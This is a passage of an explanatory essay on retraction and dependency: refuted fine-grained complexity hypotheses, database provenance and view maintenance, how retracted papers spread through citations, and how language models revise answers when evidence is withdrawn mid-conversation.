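- Conclusion L: planning the rod's motion takes about n² steps.

R is still a valid theorem, but H is false, so the argument no longer supports L. L may still be true, because R only converts a rod planner into a 3SUM algorithm, not the reverse. Papers that state only "if H, then L" need no retraction, although the statement is now vacuously true. Papers that cite L as evidence that a faster planner is impossible need amending.

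Other results fared differently, depending on what they relied on. Tree edit distance, the smallest total weight of edits that turns one labelled tree into another, has reductions to and from shortest paths, so its bound is false. *Range Queries for Permutation Pattern Matching* (2026) discusses bounds that lost their support, but it also proves, without using the hypotheses, that two problems are equivalent.

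| Claim | What it rested on | Status after the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Tree edit distance takes about n³ steps | Shortest paths hypothesis, with reductions both ways | False: O(n^2.9995) suffices |
| Planning the rod's motion takes about n² steps | 3SUM hypothesis, with a reduction one way | Unsupported by 3SUM, not refuted |
| The equivalence in *Range Queries* | No hypothesis | Proved |

A coherence theorist could keep L, since it conflicts with nothing known and nobody has found a faster planner. Failed attempts are some evidence, but they were also a main reason for believing H. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reproduces a two-year-old draft that lists the many failed attempts on 3SUM. The draft treats them as worth noting but not as mathematical evidence, and offers little else beyond the writer's opinion. L is therefore a reasonable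 conjecture, but a refutable hypothesis no longer supports it. Fischer expects many of the affected problems to stay hard for other reasons.

### What a weaker hypothesis could restore

A weaker hypothesis about 3SUM can restore only a correspondingly weaker bound for the rod problem. The rod construction quickly turns n numbers into a number of obstacles proportional to n, so if 3SUM needed n^1.9 steps, the rod problem would too. Assuming any such exponent is risky at present, because *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers found several improvements within days of the announcement.

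Sometimes only a clearly defined part of a hypothesis is refuted. A conjecture about multiplying matrices with advance hints had implied that if certain data structures for distances in a changing network answer queries very fast, they cannot have an update time of n^(2−δ) for any δ > 0. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the conjecture only for very thin matrices. The bound now needs new evidence for δ up to 0.1204, but withdrawing the whole conjecture would have been over-retraction because the surviving cases still rule out updates in O(n^1.87) steps.

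They also suggest limiting the old hypotheses to "combinatorial" algorithms, a loosely defined class that excludes fast matrix multiplication. This may not help for 3SUM, because Chan and colleagues solve it in substantially fewer than n² steps without matrix multiplication, and leave readers to decide whether their method counts as combinatorial.

Another candidate is the hypothesis that it takes about m^(4/3) steps to decide, for each of a network's m edges, whether it belongs to a triangle. This is still open when the network's three groups of points are similar in size, because the new algorithm needs one group to be much smaller than the others. Many older proofs went from 3SUM through this balanced case to their conclusions, so assuming the hypothesis for that case would restore their last step. It would not restore the rod's bound, which comes from 3SUM without passing through triangles.

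Fischer found a different premise for the rod in October. The k-AP hypothesis was that, for k of at least 4, deciding whether a set of whole numbers up to N contains k equally spaced members takes about N² steps. Replacing the three walls with k walls leaves the proof almost unchanged, and the same substitution restored many other geometric bounds. It did not work for the problem of finding three points on a line among n points in the plane, because that proof starts from 3SUM directly. Only the recorded proofs could show which bounds would transfer, so a ranking of conclusions by plausibility could not have replaced these pedigrees.

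The replacement lasted until November, when *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) and *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (Alman, Li and colleagues, 2026) both refuted the k-AP hypothesis, again with algorithms that AI models had largely found. Fischer now lists the geometric problems as open again. The rod bound had lost its support twice without anyone finding a faster planner. Fischer had trusted the k-AP hypothesis partly because algebraic methods like those used on 3SUM had never extended to such problems, but the new algorithms are algebraic.

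*Classifying Identities* (2026), which proposed the k-AP hypothesis, notes that a stronger assumption supports more results but is less plausible. *Amortized Cell-Probe Lower Bounds for Dynamic Boolean Problems* (2026) proves bounds for problems on changing data without assuming any hypothesis. These bounds grow only somewhat faster than a logarithm, while the old conditional ones grew like a power of n, but they would still hold if a hypothesis were later refuted.

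## Three meanings of "depends on": lineage, sufficient sets and counterfactual dependence

To withdraw what depends on an error, people first have to decide what "depends on" means. Database theory offers three exact meanings, and an item may depend on an error under one meaning but not another. A database stores data in tables, and a query is a fixed rule for computing new rows from the stored ones. Because the query specifies the whole computation, researchers can prove which input rows an output row needs. They call the record of how a row was computed its provenance.

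### Lineage and sufficient sets

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) introduces the main definitions using the example of a travel portal. One table lists travel agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists their tours. A query returns the name and number of every agency that offers a boat tour. The result includes BayTours because of three rows: its entry in the agency table (t1), a boat tour to Santa Cruz (t5) and a boat tour to Monterey (t6).

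The lineage of an output row is the set of all input rows used to produce it, here {t1, t5, t6}. A sufficient set, which Cheney and colleagues call a witness, is a group of input rows that can produce the output by itself. BayTours needs only one boat tour to qualify, so {t1, t5} and {t1, t6} are both sufficient. The why-provenance of an output row is a collection of witnesses that a program can compute from the query and the data.

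Suppose the Monterey tour (t6) does not exist. Withdrawing everything that has t6 in its lineage would remove BayTours from the result, which is over-retraction because {t1, t5} is still complete. If the agency entry (t1) is wrong instead, both sets lose a member and BayTours must be withdrawn.

Lineage also varies with how the query is written. Take a table with the rows t = (1, 2) and t′ = (1, 3). One query copies every row. Another copies a row if the table contains a row with the same first value, which is always true because the row matches itself. The two queries return the same rows from any table, but the second also matches t with t′, so the lineage of its output (1, 2) includes t′. The why-provenance of that output contains {t, t′} as well as {t}.

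Dropping every set that contains a smaller one leaves only {t} for both queries. Cheney and colleagues report a proof that equivalent queries always have the same minimal sets. Lineage therefore describes how a program computed its result, while the minimal sets depend only on the data and on which results the query returns. The minimal sets correspond to the labels in de Kleer's assumption-based system.

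### Provenance polynomials

How-provenance also records how the inputs combined. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, write it as a polynomial with one variable for each input row. Rows that the query uses together are multiplied, and alternative ways of reaching the same output are added. Their example starts from three rows:

| Row | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | a | b | c |
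| r | d | b | e |
| s | f | g | e |

The query pairs up rows, and may pair a row with itself. From each pair it outputs the A-value of one row and the C-value of the other, once if the two rows have the same B-value and once more if they have the same C-value.

There are three ways to derive the output (d, e). Row r paired with itself matches once on B and once on C, which adds r² twice. Rows r and s both contain e in C, so pairing them adds rs. The polynomial is therefore 2r² + rs. For (f, e), the same steps with r and s swapped give 2s² + rs.

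Withdrawing a row means setting its variable to zero. If s = 0, then 2r² + rs becomes 2r², which is not zero, so (d, e) remains. But 2s² + rs becomes 0, so (f, e) disappears. Both outputs have the lineage {r, s}, so the difference can't be seen from lineage alone. The UMass lecture slides *Data provenance* work through the opposite case, where r is the bad row.

| Output | Lineage | Polynomial | If s = 0 | If r = 0 |
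|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, c) | {p} | 2p² | 2p² | 2p² |
| (a, e) | {p, r} | pr | pr | 0 |
| (d, c) | {p, r} | pr | pr | 0 |
| (d, e) | {r, s} | 2r² + rs | 2r² | 0 |
| (f, e) | {r, s} | 2s² + rs | 0 | 2s² |

The same polynomials can be used to compute confidence in a conclusion. *Provenance, Semirings, and K-Relations* (Suciu, 2026) gives the example of a database that concludes that cats eat something gray. One derivation uses the facts that cats eat mice (confidence 0.9) and that mice are gray (0.6), and the other uses the facts that cats eat rats (0.9) and that rats are gray (0.8). Multiplying within each derivation and taking the higher result gives 0.72. If a zoologist then withdraws the claim that cats eat rats, the conclusion survives, but its confidence falls to 0.54. Checking only whether the conclusion still has support would miss this loss.

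Most retractions need less detail than a full polynomial. Suciu starts from 2x²y + xy + 5y² + xz. Dropping the coefficients and exponents leaves xy + y + xz, which is the why-provenance. The term xy is redundant because y is enough by itself, so the minimal version is y + xz. This still determines whether the output survives any given deletion, since it survives if y remains or if both x and z do. Reducing it further to the lineage, {x, y, z}, loses the information about which combinations of inputs are enough.

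### Conclusions that survive any single removal

An output depends counterfactually on an input if removing that input, with all else fixed, would change the output. BayTours depends counterfactually on its agency entry but not on either of its boat tours. The test is intuitive, and anyone who can rerun the query can apply it, but it fails when a conclusion has more support than it needs.

Suppose the pharmacy records that a drug interacts with grapefruit juice if at least two of four sources report it. The manufacturer's label (L), a handbook (H) and a trial (T) report the interaction, and a patient registry does not. Removing any one source leaves at least two reports, so the conclusion does not depend counterfactually on any single source, even though the three reports are its only support. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this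 kind to show that a system that records only counterfactual links may record none.

Sufficient sets describe the case correctly. The minimal ones are {L, H}, {L, T} and {H, T}, which can be written as the polynomial LH + LT + HT. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (Sen, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for a query that keeps a group of three rows only if at least two are present. Setting T to zero leaves LH, so the conclusion stands. If H is also set to zero, the whole polynomial is zero and the conclusion is no longer supported.

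The missing links cause under-retraction when errors are found one after another. Suppose a journal retracts the trial in March and the publisher withdraws the handbook in June. A system that tested for counterfactual links only when it stored the conclusion has no link to follow on either date, so the interaction stays on file with one source instead of two. Repeating the test after the March retraction would fix this, because the label and the handbook are then each necessary. But if both withdrawals arrive together, testing them one at a time still finds no link. *A Core Calculus for Provenance* (2013) notes a similar limit on its own method, which gives no guarantee for several independent changes at different places.

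In *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) repair the definition by allowing other rows to be removed first. A row is an actual cause of an answer if removing some set of other rows, called a contingency set, leaves the answer in place but makes it depend counterfactually on the row. If Γ is the smallest such set, the row's responsibility is 1/(1 + |Γ|). The trial becomes necessary once the label is removed, so its responsibility is 1/2. The label and the handbook also have responsibility 1/2, and the registry has responsibility 0.

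They apply the measure to a film database, where a search for the genres of films directed by "Burton" unexpectedly returns "Musical". The rows for Tim Burton's *Sweeney Todd* and for each of three directors named Burton have a responsibility of 1/3. The row for *Manon Lescaut*, by the lesser-known Humphrey Burton, has 1/5. No row reaches 1, so deleting any single row would leave the genre in the result. The ranking still helps a user discover that "Musical" appears because the search matched three different people.

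Chae and colleagues show that a system needs to store only one sufficient set, which they call a certificate, to detect when a conclusion needs rechecking. Suppose the pharmacy has stored {L, H}. If the journal retracts the trial, the pharmacy doesn't need to recheck the conclusion, because the label and the handbook still establish it. If the publisher withdraws the handbook first, the pharmacy rechecks all the remaining sources, finds that the label and the trial suffice, and stores {L, T} instead.

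Chae and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps every stored conclusion consistent with the current inputs, whether corrections arrive one at a time or together. The proof assumes that the program applies its rules correctly, that the rules and the inputs they use stay the same and have no circular dependencies, and that each recheck uses all the inputs, including those outside the certificate. A pharmacy that rechecked only the label and the handbook would wrongly drop the interaction. The procedure can save a lot of storage, since a rule that needs any ten of twenty agreeing sources has 184,756 minimal sufficient sets.

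### Updating stored results after a deletion

Databases often store the result of a query so they don't have to recompute it for every user. Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian (1993), in *Maintaining Views Incrementally*, describe two ways to update only the affected part of that result after a deletion.

One method is counting, in which the database stores with each row the number of ways to derive it. When an input is deleted, the database subtracts the derivations that used it and removes the row if the count reaches zero. In the example of Green and colleagues, (d, e) and (f, e) each start with a count of three, and deleting s reduces (d, e) to two and (f, e) to zero. Keeping the count takes little or no computation beyond computing the row, and the method removes exactly the right rows when the rules don't feed back into themselves. But a high count does not mean that the derivations are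 independent, since all three derivations of (d, e) use r.

Counting can fail when rules are recursive, meaning that a conclusion can serve as a premise for the rule that produced it. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2017) gives an example that can be recast in terms of trust between documents. A document is reliable if an editor has approved it or a reliable document cites it. Editors have approved documents a, b and d. Documents a and b cite c, c cites d, and d cites e.

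If we add a citation from e back to c and the editors withdraw all three approvals, counting removes a and b and subtracts their support from c, but c keeps one derivation, from e. Document e is supported by d, and d by c. So c, d and e stay on the reliable list with a count of one each, even though no approvals remain. The ward handbook and the ward poster that cited each other would remain for the same reason.

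Gupta and colleagues' method for recursive rules deletes and then re-derives, the same two-phase procedure that truth maintenance systems use. It handles the circle correctly by deleting all five documents and restoring none.

Deleting documents and then restoring some of them creates unnecessary work. Suppose only a loses its approval in the original example, without the extra citation. The database deletes a, c, d and e, then restores d because an editor approved it, c because b cites it, and e because d cites it. Three of the four deletions were needless, and a program that read the list between the two phases would find sound documents missing.

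Re-deriving can also take longer than starting again, because the database has to work backwards through the rules to look for another derivation of each deleted row. On a benchmark that traces paths through a network with a million links, Hu and colleagues found that deleting 1,000 facts took 28 minutes on average. Rebuilding the stored result from scratch, after a larger deletion, took 68 seconds. *A Differential Datalog Interpreter* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which a user deletes every input. Rebuilding then takes no work, but this method still works through the deletions fact by fact.

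Hu and colleagues reduced the 28 minutes to about 10 seconds by combining the two methods. For each row, their database keeps one count of recursive derivations and another of everything else, including direct entries such as an editor's approval. It never deletes a row whose nonrecursive count is above zero, so in the example it deletes only a and c, restores c, and never touches e. Another method looks for an alternative derivation before deleting each row. With counting added, this method took 247 seconds on the network benchmark, but on a set of 255 million facts it took about 1 second, compared with 179 for Hu and colleagues' combination. Which combination is faster therefore depends on the rules and the data.

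### Which meaning each purpose needs

Guaranteeing that no dependent result is missed requires recording lineage. *Provenance Traces* (2008) requires a correct record to link each part of the input to every part of the output that might change if that input did. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) proves that no program can always decide whether a correct record is as small as possible. Practical systems therefore err on the side of too many links, since a missing link can hide an error and extra ones only take time to check. Because lineage can include these extra links, it is a list of results to check, and deleting everything on it would retract too much.

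Even a complete list of contributing rows can miss results that depend on something being absent. If the pharmacy lists drugs with no reported interactions, a single false report keeps a drug off the list. Retracting the report should put the drug back, but the drug has no output row whose lineage anyone could search. Grädel and Tannen (2024), in *Provenance Analysis and Semiring Semantics for First-Order Logic*, handle such cases by giving each fact and its negation separate variables, so that a polynomial can include absent facts. According to *Data Flow Control* (2026), no form of provenance polynomial is universally accepted yet for operations such as subtracting one table from another, and recording provenance always slows a database down.

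Sufficient sets are the right record for deciding what to recompute, since a conclusion can stay as it is if one of its sets is intact. But finding these sets can be hard. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (2023) shows that for some recursive queries it is NP-hard to decide whether a given set of rows belongs to the why-provenance of an answer. Green and colleagues note that recursion can also produce infinitely many derivations, in which case the polynomial has infinitely many terms. Storing one certificate when the program draws a conclusion avoids much of this work, as long as the program has a record of which inputs it used.

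Counterfactual dependence measures the effect of a source. To count the entries in its dosing table that differ because of the withdrawn paper, the pharmacy should compute the table with and without the paper and compare the two. Lineage would overstate the number by including entries that other sources also support. The comparison takes one extra run of the query, whereas Meliou and colleagues prove that ranking rows by responsibility is NP-hard for some queries. For a language model, the extra run would mean retraining without the paper, so researchers usually estimate a document's influence statistically.

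## How retractions travel through scientific citations

A database can record which rows a result needs, but a scientific paper has only a reference list, which can include works its findings don't depend on. The papers that cite a retracted one are therefore a list of places to check, like the lineage of a database row. In *Towards Knowledge Maintenance in Scientific Digital Libraries with the Keystone Framework* (2020), Fu and Schneider estimated that more than 800,000 articles directly cite a retracted paper.

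### Keystone citations

Fu and Schneider treat a paper as one or more main findings supported by an argument. A keystone statement is one that would threaten the argument if it were unreliable, and a keystone citation supports such a statement. Citations that give background, criticise earlier work, honour a pioneer or explain why a study seemed worth doing are not part of the argument.

Suppose a paper on tablet coatings cites the withdrawn dose paper in its introduction, as one of several studies of the drug. The coating paper reports its own measurements of how fast the coating dissolves, so the retraction doesn't affect its finding. At most, its reference to the dose paper needs a retraction note.

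A meta-analysis depends on its sources more directly, because it pools several trials into one estimate. In the simplest version, this is the weighted average Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ, where xᵢ is the effect in trial i and wᵢ is the trial's weight, which is larger for more precise trials. Suppose three trials found that a drug lowers blood pressure by 12, 2 and 4 points, and their weights are 2, 1 and 1. The pooled estimate is (24 + 2 + 4)/4 = 7.5 points. If a journal retracts the first trial, removing it lowers the estimate to (2 + 4)/2 = 3 points.

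A meta-analysis is usually part of a systematic review, which surveys all the studies on a question. Reviewers may discuss a trial without pooling its data, in which case retracting the trial does not change the pooled estimate.

Fu and Schneider also ask whether a keystone citation refers to one work or several, since losing the only source is riskier than losing one of three. And they check whether the support comes from the cited paper's own findings. In one influential study of Alzheimer's disease in mice, the researchers used a protein called PSD-95 as a marker of healthy connections between brain cells. To support this choice, they cited a paper whose experiments did not involve the protein, but whose introduction summarised other papers that did. If a journal retracted one of those other papers, a search for papers that cite it directly would not find the mouse study.

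To test the framework, Fu and Schneider used a programming error in chemistry. Chemists often identify a molecule by comparing its measured magnetic signals with signals calculated for candidate structures. One widely used script for the calculation gave different results on different operating systems, because each system sorted files in its own order. The chemists who discovered this listed ten recent papers as affected. Fu, who is a chemist, read all ten:

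- Three cited the protocol for a way of fitting data that it had taken from an earlier work.
- Two used only a step that comes before the faulty script.
- One mentioned the method in its introduction as a past success.
- Four used the calculated signals to support findings in their abstracts or conclusions.

Treating all ten papers as wrong would have meant rejecting at least six sound ones. The other four may also be sound, because the error arose only on some systems, and the papers did not give enough detail for anyone but their authors to tell whether they were affected.

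This required a specialist to read every paper. For a source with hundreds of citations, Fu and Schneider suggest that an expert write a checklist for non-experts to apply. But no checklist would catch a claim that authors repeat without citing anything. Of 115 review papers that made a questionable claim about iron levels in Alzheimer's disease, eight gave no source for it.

### Medical reviews recomputed without retracted trials

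In medicine, researchers can test whether a meta-analysis depends on a retracted trial by repeating the calculation without it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, the first VITALITY study, published in the *BMJ*. They collected 1,330 retracted randomised trials, searched their 82,398 citations for systematic reviews that had pooled the data, and found 847. Student volunteers working in two independent groups extracted the numbers, and the researchers reproduced 3,902 meta-analyses almost exactly. They then reran each meta-analysis without the retracted trials, using the same methods.

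The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, and statistical significance changed in 16.0%. At least one changed in 20.6%, and both in 3.9%. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. Because nearly four in five kept both their direction and their significance, withdrawing every meta-analysis that contained a retracted trial would mostly have been over-retraction, though leaving them all in place would have been under-retraction for many of the rest.

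These percentages measure how much the results depended on the retracted trials, not how wrong those trials were. Removing a sound trial from a small meta-analysis can also change its significance. The direction of the result changed about as often when the trials had been retracted for reasons unrelated to their data (8.0%) as when the data were at fault (8.5%). The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses of ten studies as in those of twenty or more. Results about harms changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), partly because fewer trials report harms.

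Xu and colleagues then found 157 clinical guidelines that drew on the 68 reviews with the most seriously affected results. As their examples show, that figure is closer to a measure of lineage than of counterfactual dependence. Bracketed ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals. A risk ratio of 1 or a difference of 0 means no effect.

| Comparison | With the retracted trials | Without them | What the guideline took from the review |
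|---|---|---|---|
| Droperidol and granisetron, risk ratio for nausea | 1.36 (1.05 to 1.77), 19 trials | 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33), 3 trials | Not this result |
| Placebo and droperidol, risk ratio for dizziness | 1.01 (0.40 to 2.54), 8 trials | No trials left | That the safety of anti-nausea drugs is well established |
| Letrozole and clomiphene, difference in number of dominant follicles | −0.40 (−1.68 to 0.89), 4 trials | 0.20 (0.17 to 0.23), 3 trials | That drugs like letrozole, used alone, have no advantage over clomiphene |

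The nausea result changed direction and was no longer significant, but the guideline had not used it. The fertility guideline did use the letrozole review. The guideline's recommendation needs to be reassessed but may still hold, because a difference in follicles does not necessarily mean a difference in pregnancies.

Of the 847 reviews, 38% came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so a check before publication could have caught the problem. The rest came out before any of their trials were retracted, so somebody would have had to tell the reviewers later. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) reports that only 5% of reviews issued a correction after a retraction.

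### Citations after a retraction

Authors continue to cite retracted papers, usually without mentioning the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022) measured this in *Continued use of retracted papers* for the 7,813 retracted papers then listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They searched the full text of open-access articles and found 13,252 passages, mostly single sentences, that cited these papers after the calendar year of retraction. They used a program to look for words such as "retract" and "withdraw" in and around each passage, and for citations of the retraction notice, then checked the matches by hand. Only 722 passages, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction.

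The search would have missed an author who only called a result "discredited". Some authors may also have submitted their papers before the notice appeared, since medical journals often take more than seven months to publish a submission. Neither is likely to explain the other 94.6%.

Some silent citations do no damage. About 61% of the mentions were in introductions and discussions, and 14% were in methods and results. A mention's section is only a rough guide to whether the citing paper's argument depended on it, and Hsiao and Schneider could not classify the section for about a fifth of the mentions. But the distribution was almost the same before the retractions, which suggests that researchers kept using the papers in the same way.

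Famous retractions are an exception. Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism was fully retracted in 2010. An earlier study that Hsiao and Schneider summarise found that 72% of the paper's citations from 2011 to 2018 acknowledged the retraction.

A retraction can also reduce citations to papers that were not retracted. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) found that after a single retraction, citations to each of the author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with similar papers by others. Citations did not fall this way when the authors had reported the error themselves. Readers seem to have been judging the authors' reliability, which is reasonable after a fraud, but dropping a finding that other laboratories have confirmed is over-retraction.

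### Following an error past the first citation

If paper B relies on a retracted paper A, and paper C relies on B, then C may depend on A without citing it. Van der Vet and Nijveen (2016), in *Propagation of errors in citation networks*, looked for such cases by tracing every chain of citations from one retracted paper. That paper, published in *Nature* in December 2012, claimed that blocking a protein called sirtuin-2 prevents a form of cell death. The journal retracted it in February 2014, after several groups failed to reproduce the result.

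By March 2015 the network contained 1,626 articles, up from 187 a year earlier. Only 57 cited the paper directly. Of those, 28 were reviews, and all but one of the reviews presented the finding as fact. To find articles that depended on the paper indirectly, van der Vet and Nijveen searched for articles on both sirtuins and this kind of cell death. Ten of the matches were in the network but did not cite the retracted paper, and none repeated its result.

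In this case, checking the direct citations would have been enough, and flagging the whole network would have been a huge over-retraction. It might also have discredited a true finding, since two later papers by other researchers suggest the original result was right. But the keyword search could only find articles that used the expected words, and barely a year had passed since the retraction. The original paper was also easy to find and cite because it was in a prominent journal.

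In a less prominent case from 2008, a journal retracted a trial of omega-3 fatty acids for lung disease because its data had been falsified. infoDOCKET's *Retracted scientific paper persists in new citations, study finds* (2021) describes how Jodi Schneider's team analyzed citations up to 2019. According to Hsiao and Schneider, the team took 35 later papers that described the trial's methods or results and found 161 papers that cited them. Of these, 23 relied on information from the trial without citing it, so a notice sent to everyone who had cited the trial would have missed them.

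### Notices, registers and alerts

A journal announces a retraction in a separate notice. NISO recommends that the notice be free to read, and that the notice and the retracted paper link to each other. The publisher should put "RETRACTED:" before the paper's title, with the colon to distinguish the label from a title that begins with "Retracted". It should also add a watermark and the retraction date to the PDF, and send the new status to databases in machine-readable form.

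These steps help people who look at the paper again. NISO also recommends that publishers inform those responsible for works that already rely heavily on the paper, such as meta-analyses, "where appropriate and feasible". The recipients decide what to do. The recommendations are voluntary and do not extend to tracing later works that rely on those works.

Registers collect retraction notices. The best known began at Retraction Watch, a blog that reports on retractions, and Crossref, an organisation that registers identifiers for publications, now runs it. Reference managers can use such data to warn authors while they write, as Zotero does by flagging retracted papers in a user's library. These warnings don't help after publication, or when a reader gets the finding from a chatbot. Xu and colleagues mention a separate service that alerts researchers when a journal retracts something they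 have already cited.

Retraction alerts depend on indexes that often disagree. Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources*, combined the retraction lists of Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science into one list of 49,924 publications. Only 3% were marked as retracted in all four sources, partly because the sources cover different publications. For 21%, at least one source marked the publication as retracted while another covered it without marking it. The gap was largest in Scopus, which had no mark for 32% of the listed publications it covered, compared with 7% for Crossref and 4% for Web of Science. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* extends the comparison to 11 databases and again reports wide disagreement.

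Some retraction marks are wrong. Schneider and colleagues checked 201 items by hand and found 115 retracted publications and 59 retraction notices. Tesseract Academy's *Scholarly record ontology* reports that OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, labels 94.5% of retraction notices as retracted research. A program that discarded everything with this label would discard those notices along with the retracted papers. Fast, automatic updates would also spread any notice that a journal had issued by mistake.

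Datasets have no comparable register. In *Managing Retractions and their Afterlife*, Curty (2025) found no retracted datasets in the Retraction Watch data, so she had to search dataset titles and descriptions for words such as "retracted", which turned up 40 datasets in five repositories. The company that sold the table with the 40 mg dose could withdraw it without the withdrawal appearing on any central list.

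### Why false beliefs outlast a retraction

People need not be stubborn or biased for a false belief to survive. LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor (2020), in *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks*, show this with a computer model in which everyone who hears of a retraction accepts it. Each person is either neutral, believes a false claim or knows that it has been retracted. At the start, one person believes the claim, one knows of the retraction and the rest are neutral. In each round, the program picks a person at random and pairs them with one of their contacts:

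- If a believer meets a neutral person, the neutral person becomes a believer.
- If someone who knows of the retraction meets a believer, the believer accepts the retraction and can pass it on.
- If someone who knows of the retraction meets a neutral person, nothing happens, because there is little reason to mention the retraction of a claim the other has never heard.

If people never stop sharing and the network is connected, the false belief always dies out. As long as one believer remains, a chain of contacts links that person to someone who knows of the retraction, and further meetings can change what someone believes or knows, so the process can stop only when no believers are left. Before dying out, the belief reached an average peak of about 40% of people in groups of 10 and 90% in groups of 1,000.

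The outcome depends on how long people keep sharing news after hearing it. In groups of 100, sharing for 400 rounds gave much the same result as sharing indefinitely. With 75 or 100 rounds, the claim spread but the retraction did not, and the remaining believers never heard it. With 25 rounds, neither spread much.

This limit also explains why a later retraction can reach more people. In a group of 100 where anyone can meet anyone, there are 4,950 possible pairs. With one believer and one person who knows of the retraction, the chance that they meet in a given round is 1 in 4,950. With 50 believers, the chance that the retraction passes to one of them is 50 in 4,950, or 1 in 99. An early retraction may therefore go stale before its holder meets anyone who needs it. With a window of 200 rounds, LaCroix and colleagues found that longer delays left fewer believers at the end.

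That is a weak argument for waiting. The model measures how many people still believe the claim at the end and leaves out what they did in the meantime, such as a pharmacy that could give many wrong doses during a delay. People in the model also draw no further conclusions from the claim, whereas in science a delay gives others time to build on it. Without a limit on sharing, delay brought no such benefit, and long delays prolonged false beliefs.

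In the model, retractions worked better when they came from the person who had introduced the claim, because they could follow the same paths through the network as the claim had. When the population was split into two groups with very few links between them, more people kept the false belief if the retraction was issued in the group where the claim had not started. LaCroix and colleagues therefore suggest that a journal publicise refutations of its own papers, even when the refutations appear elsewhere.

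They left journals and search engines out of the model, but argue that a well-connected source that kept repeating the retraction indefinitely would restore the conditions under which false beliefs die out. A complete register connected to every reference manager could be such a source for authors. It would correct copies of the claim, but not the conclusions people had already drawn from it, unless somebody had recorded which conclusions depended on it.

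## What language models do with a retraction notice

Many people who would once have looked up a paper now ask a language model about it. Whether the answer reflects a retraction depends largely on where the notice is: in the conversation, in the model's training data, or in a database the model can search.

### Evidence withdrawn during a conversation

In the test by Park and colleagues, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if none does, the one with the highest score. The test separates cases where withdrawing a statement should change the answer from cases where it should not. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 7, 9 and 5, and the user withdraws the statement that B has priority. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. If A had scored 10, the right choice would have changed to A.

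The test used ten models with downloadable weights: Qwen3 and Gemma 3 in three sizes each, Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion weights), Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B. Before the withdrawal, the models almost always chose correctly.

The averages after it are 93.1% where the answer should change and 46.7% where it should stay, but models differ widely. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of them, before and after fine-tuning on questions of the same kind.

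| Model | Answer should stay: before | After | Answer should change: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 29.2 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.7 | 99.0 | 55.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.1 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 99.3 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 14B behaved almost as if withdrawing "B has priority" meant "do not choose B". That rule gives the right answer in exactly the cases where the answer should change. The smaller Qwen model made the same mistake less often, so increasing model size alone does not fix it.

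A truth maintenance system removes a withdrawn premise and recomputes what still has support. A language model continues a conversation that still contains the withdrawn statement and the model's first answer, followed by an instruction to disregard that statement. To see which parts of the conversation mattered, Park and colleagues blocked the last step of the model's processing from drawing directly on some of the text. On the candidate task, when the answer should have stayed the same, blocking the original evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, while blocking the model's first answer raised it by 0.9. The first answer therefore does not seem to be the main thing that misled the models, though the other tasks showed no consistent pattern.

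The other tasks were bAbI, which involves tracking a changing situation, and two sets of logic problems, FOLIO and ProofWriter. The next table gives the ten models' average accuracy, in per cent, when they answered directly and when they first wrote a brief reason.

| Task | Should stay: direct | With a written reason | Should change: direct | With a written reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
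| bAbI | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

Some of the low scores reflect the difficulty of the problems. On ProofWriter, the models were right only 52.7% of the time before any retraction. On bAbI, the usual pattern reversed, and models that answered directly were more likely to keep an answer they should have changed.

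Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped little. Across five models and four tasks, it raised accuracy by 3.2 points in cases where the answer should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for a general instruction to be accurate. Fine-tuning helped far more on the task the models were trained on, but the gains transferred poorly to other tasks. After training on the candidates task, the models' accuracy in cases where the answer should stay the same rose by an average of 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI, and Llama's score on FOLIO fell from 16.4% to 5.6%. Park and colleagues leave open whether the models learned to reassess evidence or only learned the regularities of each task, but the weak transfer suggests the latter.

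A program that controls the conversation could avoid the problem by starting a new one with only the remaining evidence. This is like emptying a database and re-entering everything except the withdrawn item. The program would also have to identify and leave out any earlier answers that relied on the withdrawn statement.

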